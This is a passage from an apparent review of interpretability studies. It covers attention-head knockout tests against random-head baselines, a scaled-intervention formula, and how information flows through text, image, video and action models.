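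Floro and Benedetto tested whether their chosen heads, which link a cultural item with the related person, differ in effect from random heads. For each of four instruction-tuned models, they drew 100 random sets of other heads from the same layers and blocked the same edges in each set. The results form a null distribution, the range of effects to expect if the choice of heads makes no difference.

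The random heads changed the strength of the link by between −0.2 and +0.2 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0. The chosen heads weakened it by 12 to 23 per cent, more than any of the 400 random draws did. With 100 draws per model, this suggests that a random choice would do as well about 1 per cent of the time or less. The chosen heads therefore differ from others in the same layers, though perhaps only in how much attention they place on these edges.

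They also varied the strength of the intervention. If $o$ is a head's normal output and $o^{\text{block}}$ its output after the knockout, the new output is

$$o^{(\lambda)} = o^{\text{block}} + \lambda\,(o - o^{\text{block}})$$

A $\lambda$ of 0 gives the knockout, a $\lambda$ of 1 gives the normal model, and larger values exaggerate the edges' contribution. In four of the eight models, the link grew steadily stronger with $\lambda$. In both Llama models, it weakened substantially at a $\lambda$ of 3. A gradual response makes a chance breakdown a less likely explanation, but the scaled difference includes the effect of renormalisation as well as the blocked tokens' content.

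### Which patterns recur

The most consistent pattern is that information collects at meaningful tokens in the prompt before moving to the last position. This pattern appears in four image models and several video models, as well as in the earlier experiments on recalling facts. In multiple-choice questions, the information often collects at the answer options. Kim and colleagues found this with video, and Ok and Lee found it with text, partly through interventions that improved accuracy rather than damaging the model. For open-ended questions about videos, the information collected around verbs and other words about time.

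The route differs between models. In π0.5, the action tokens need direct access to the images, perhaps because the model generates actions with a separate component. OpenVLA differs from π0.5 in its attention mask and in how it generates actions, so comparing the two cannot show which difference matters. The route also varies by task within a single model, as the video experiments showed for actions and counts.

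Findings about exact layers generalise less well. The two stages of visual integration appeared in all four LLaVA models, but these share an image encoder and similar training data. Kim and colleagues describe the transfer from video to question without dividing it into two stages. The findings on the language trigger and the name shortcut each come from a single architecture. Even within one architecture, the layers were hard to predict. *Deneb-Vritra* recorded its predictions in advance and placed the reading of names in the first third of the network, but found it in the middle.
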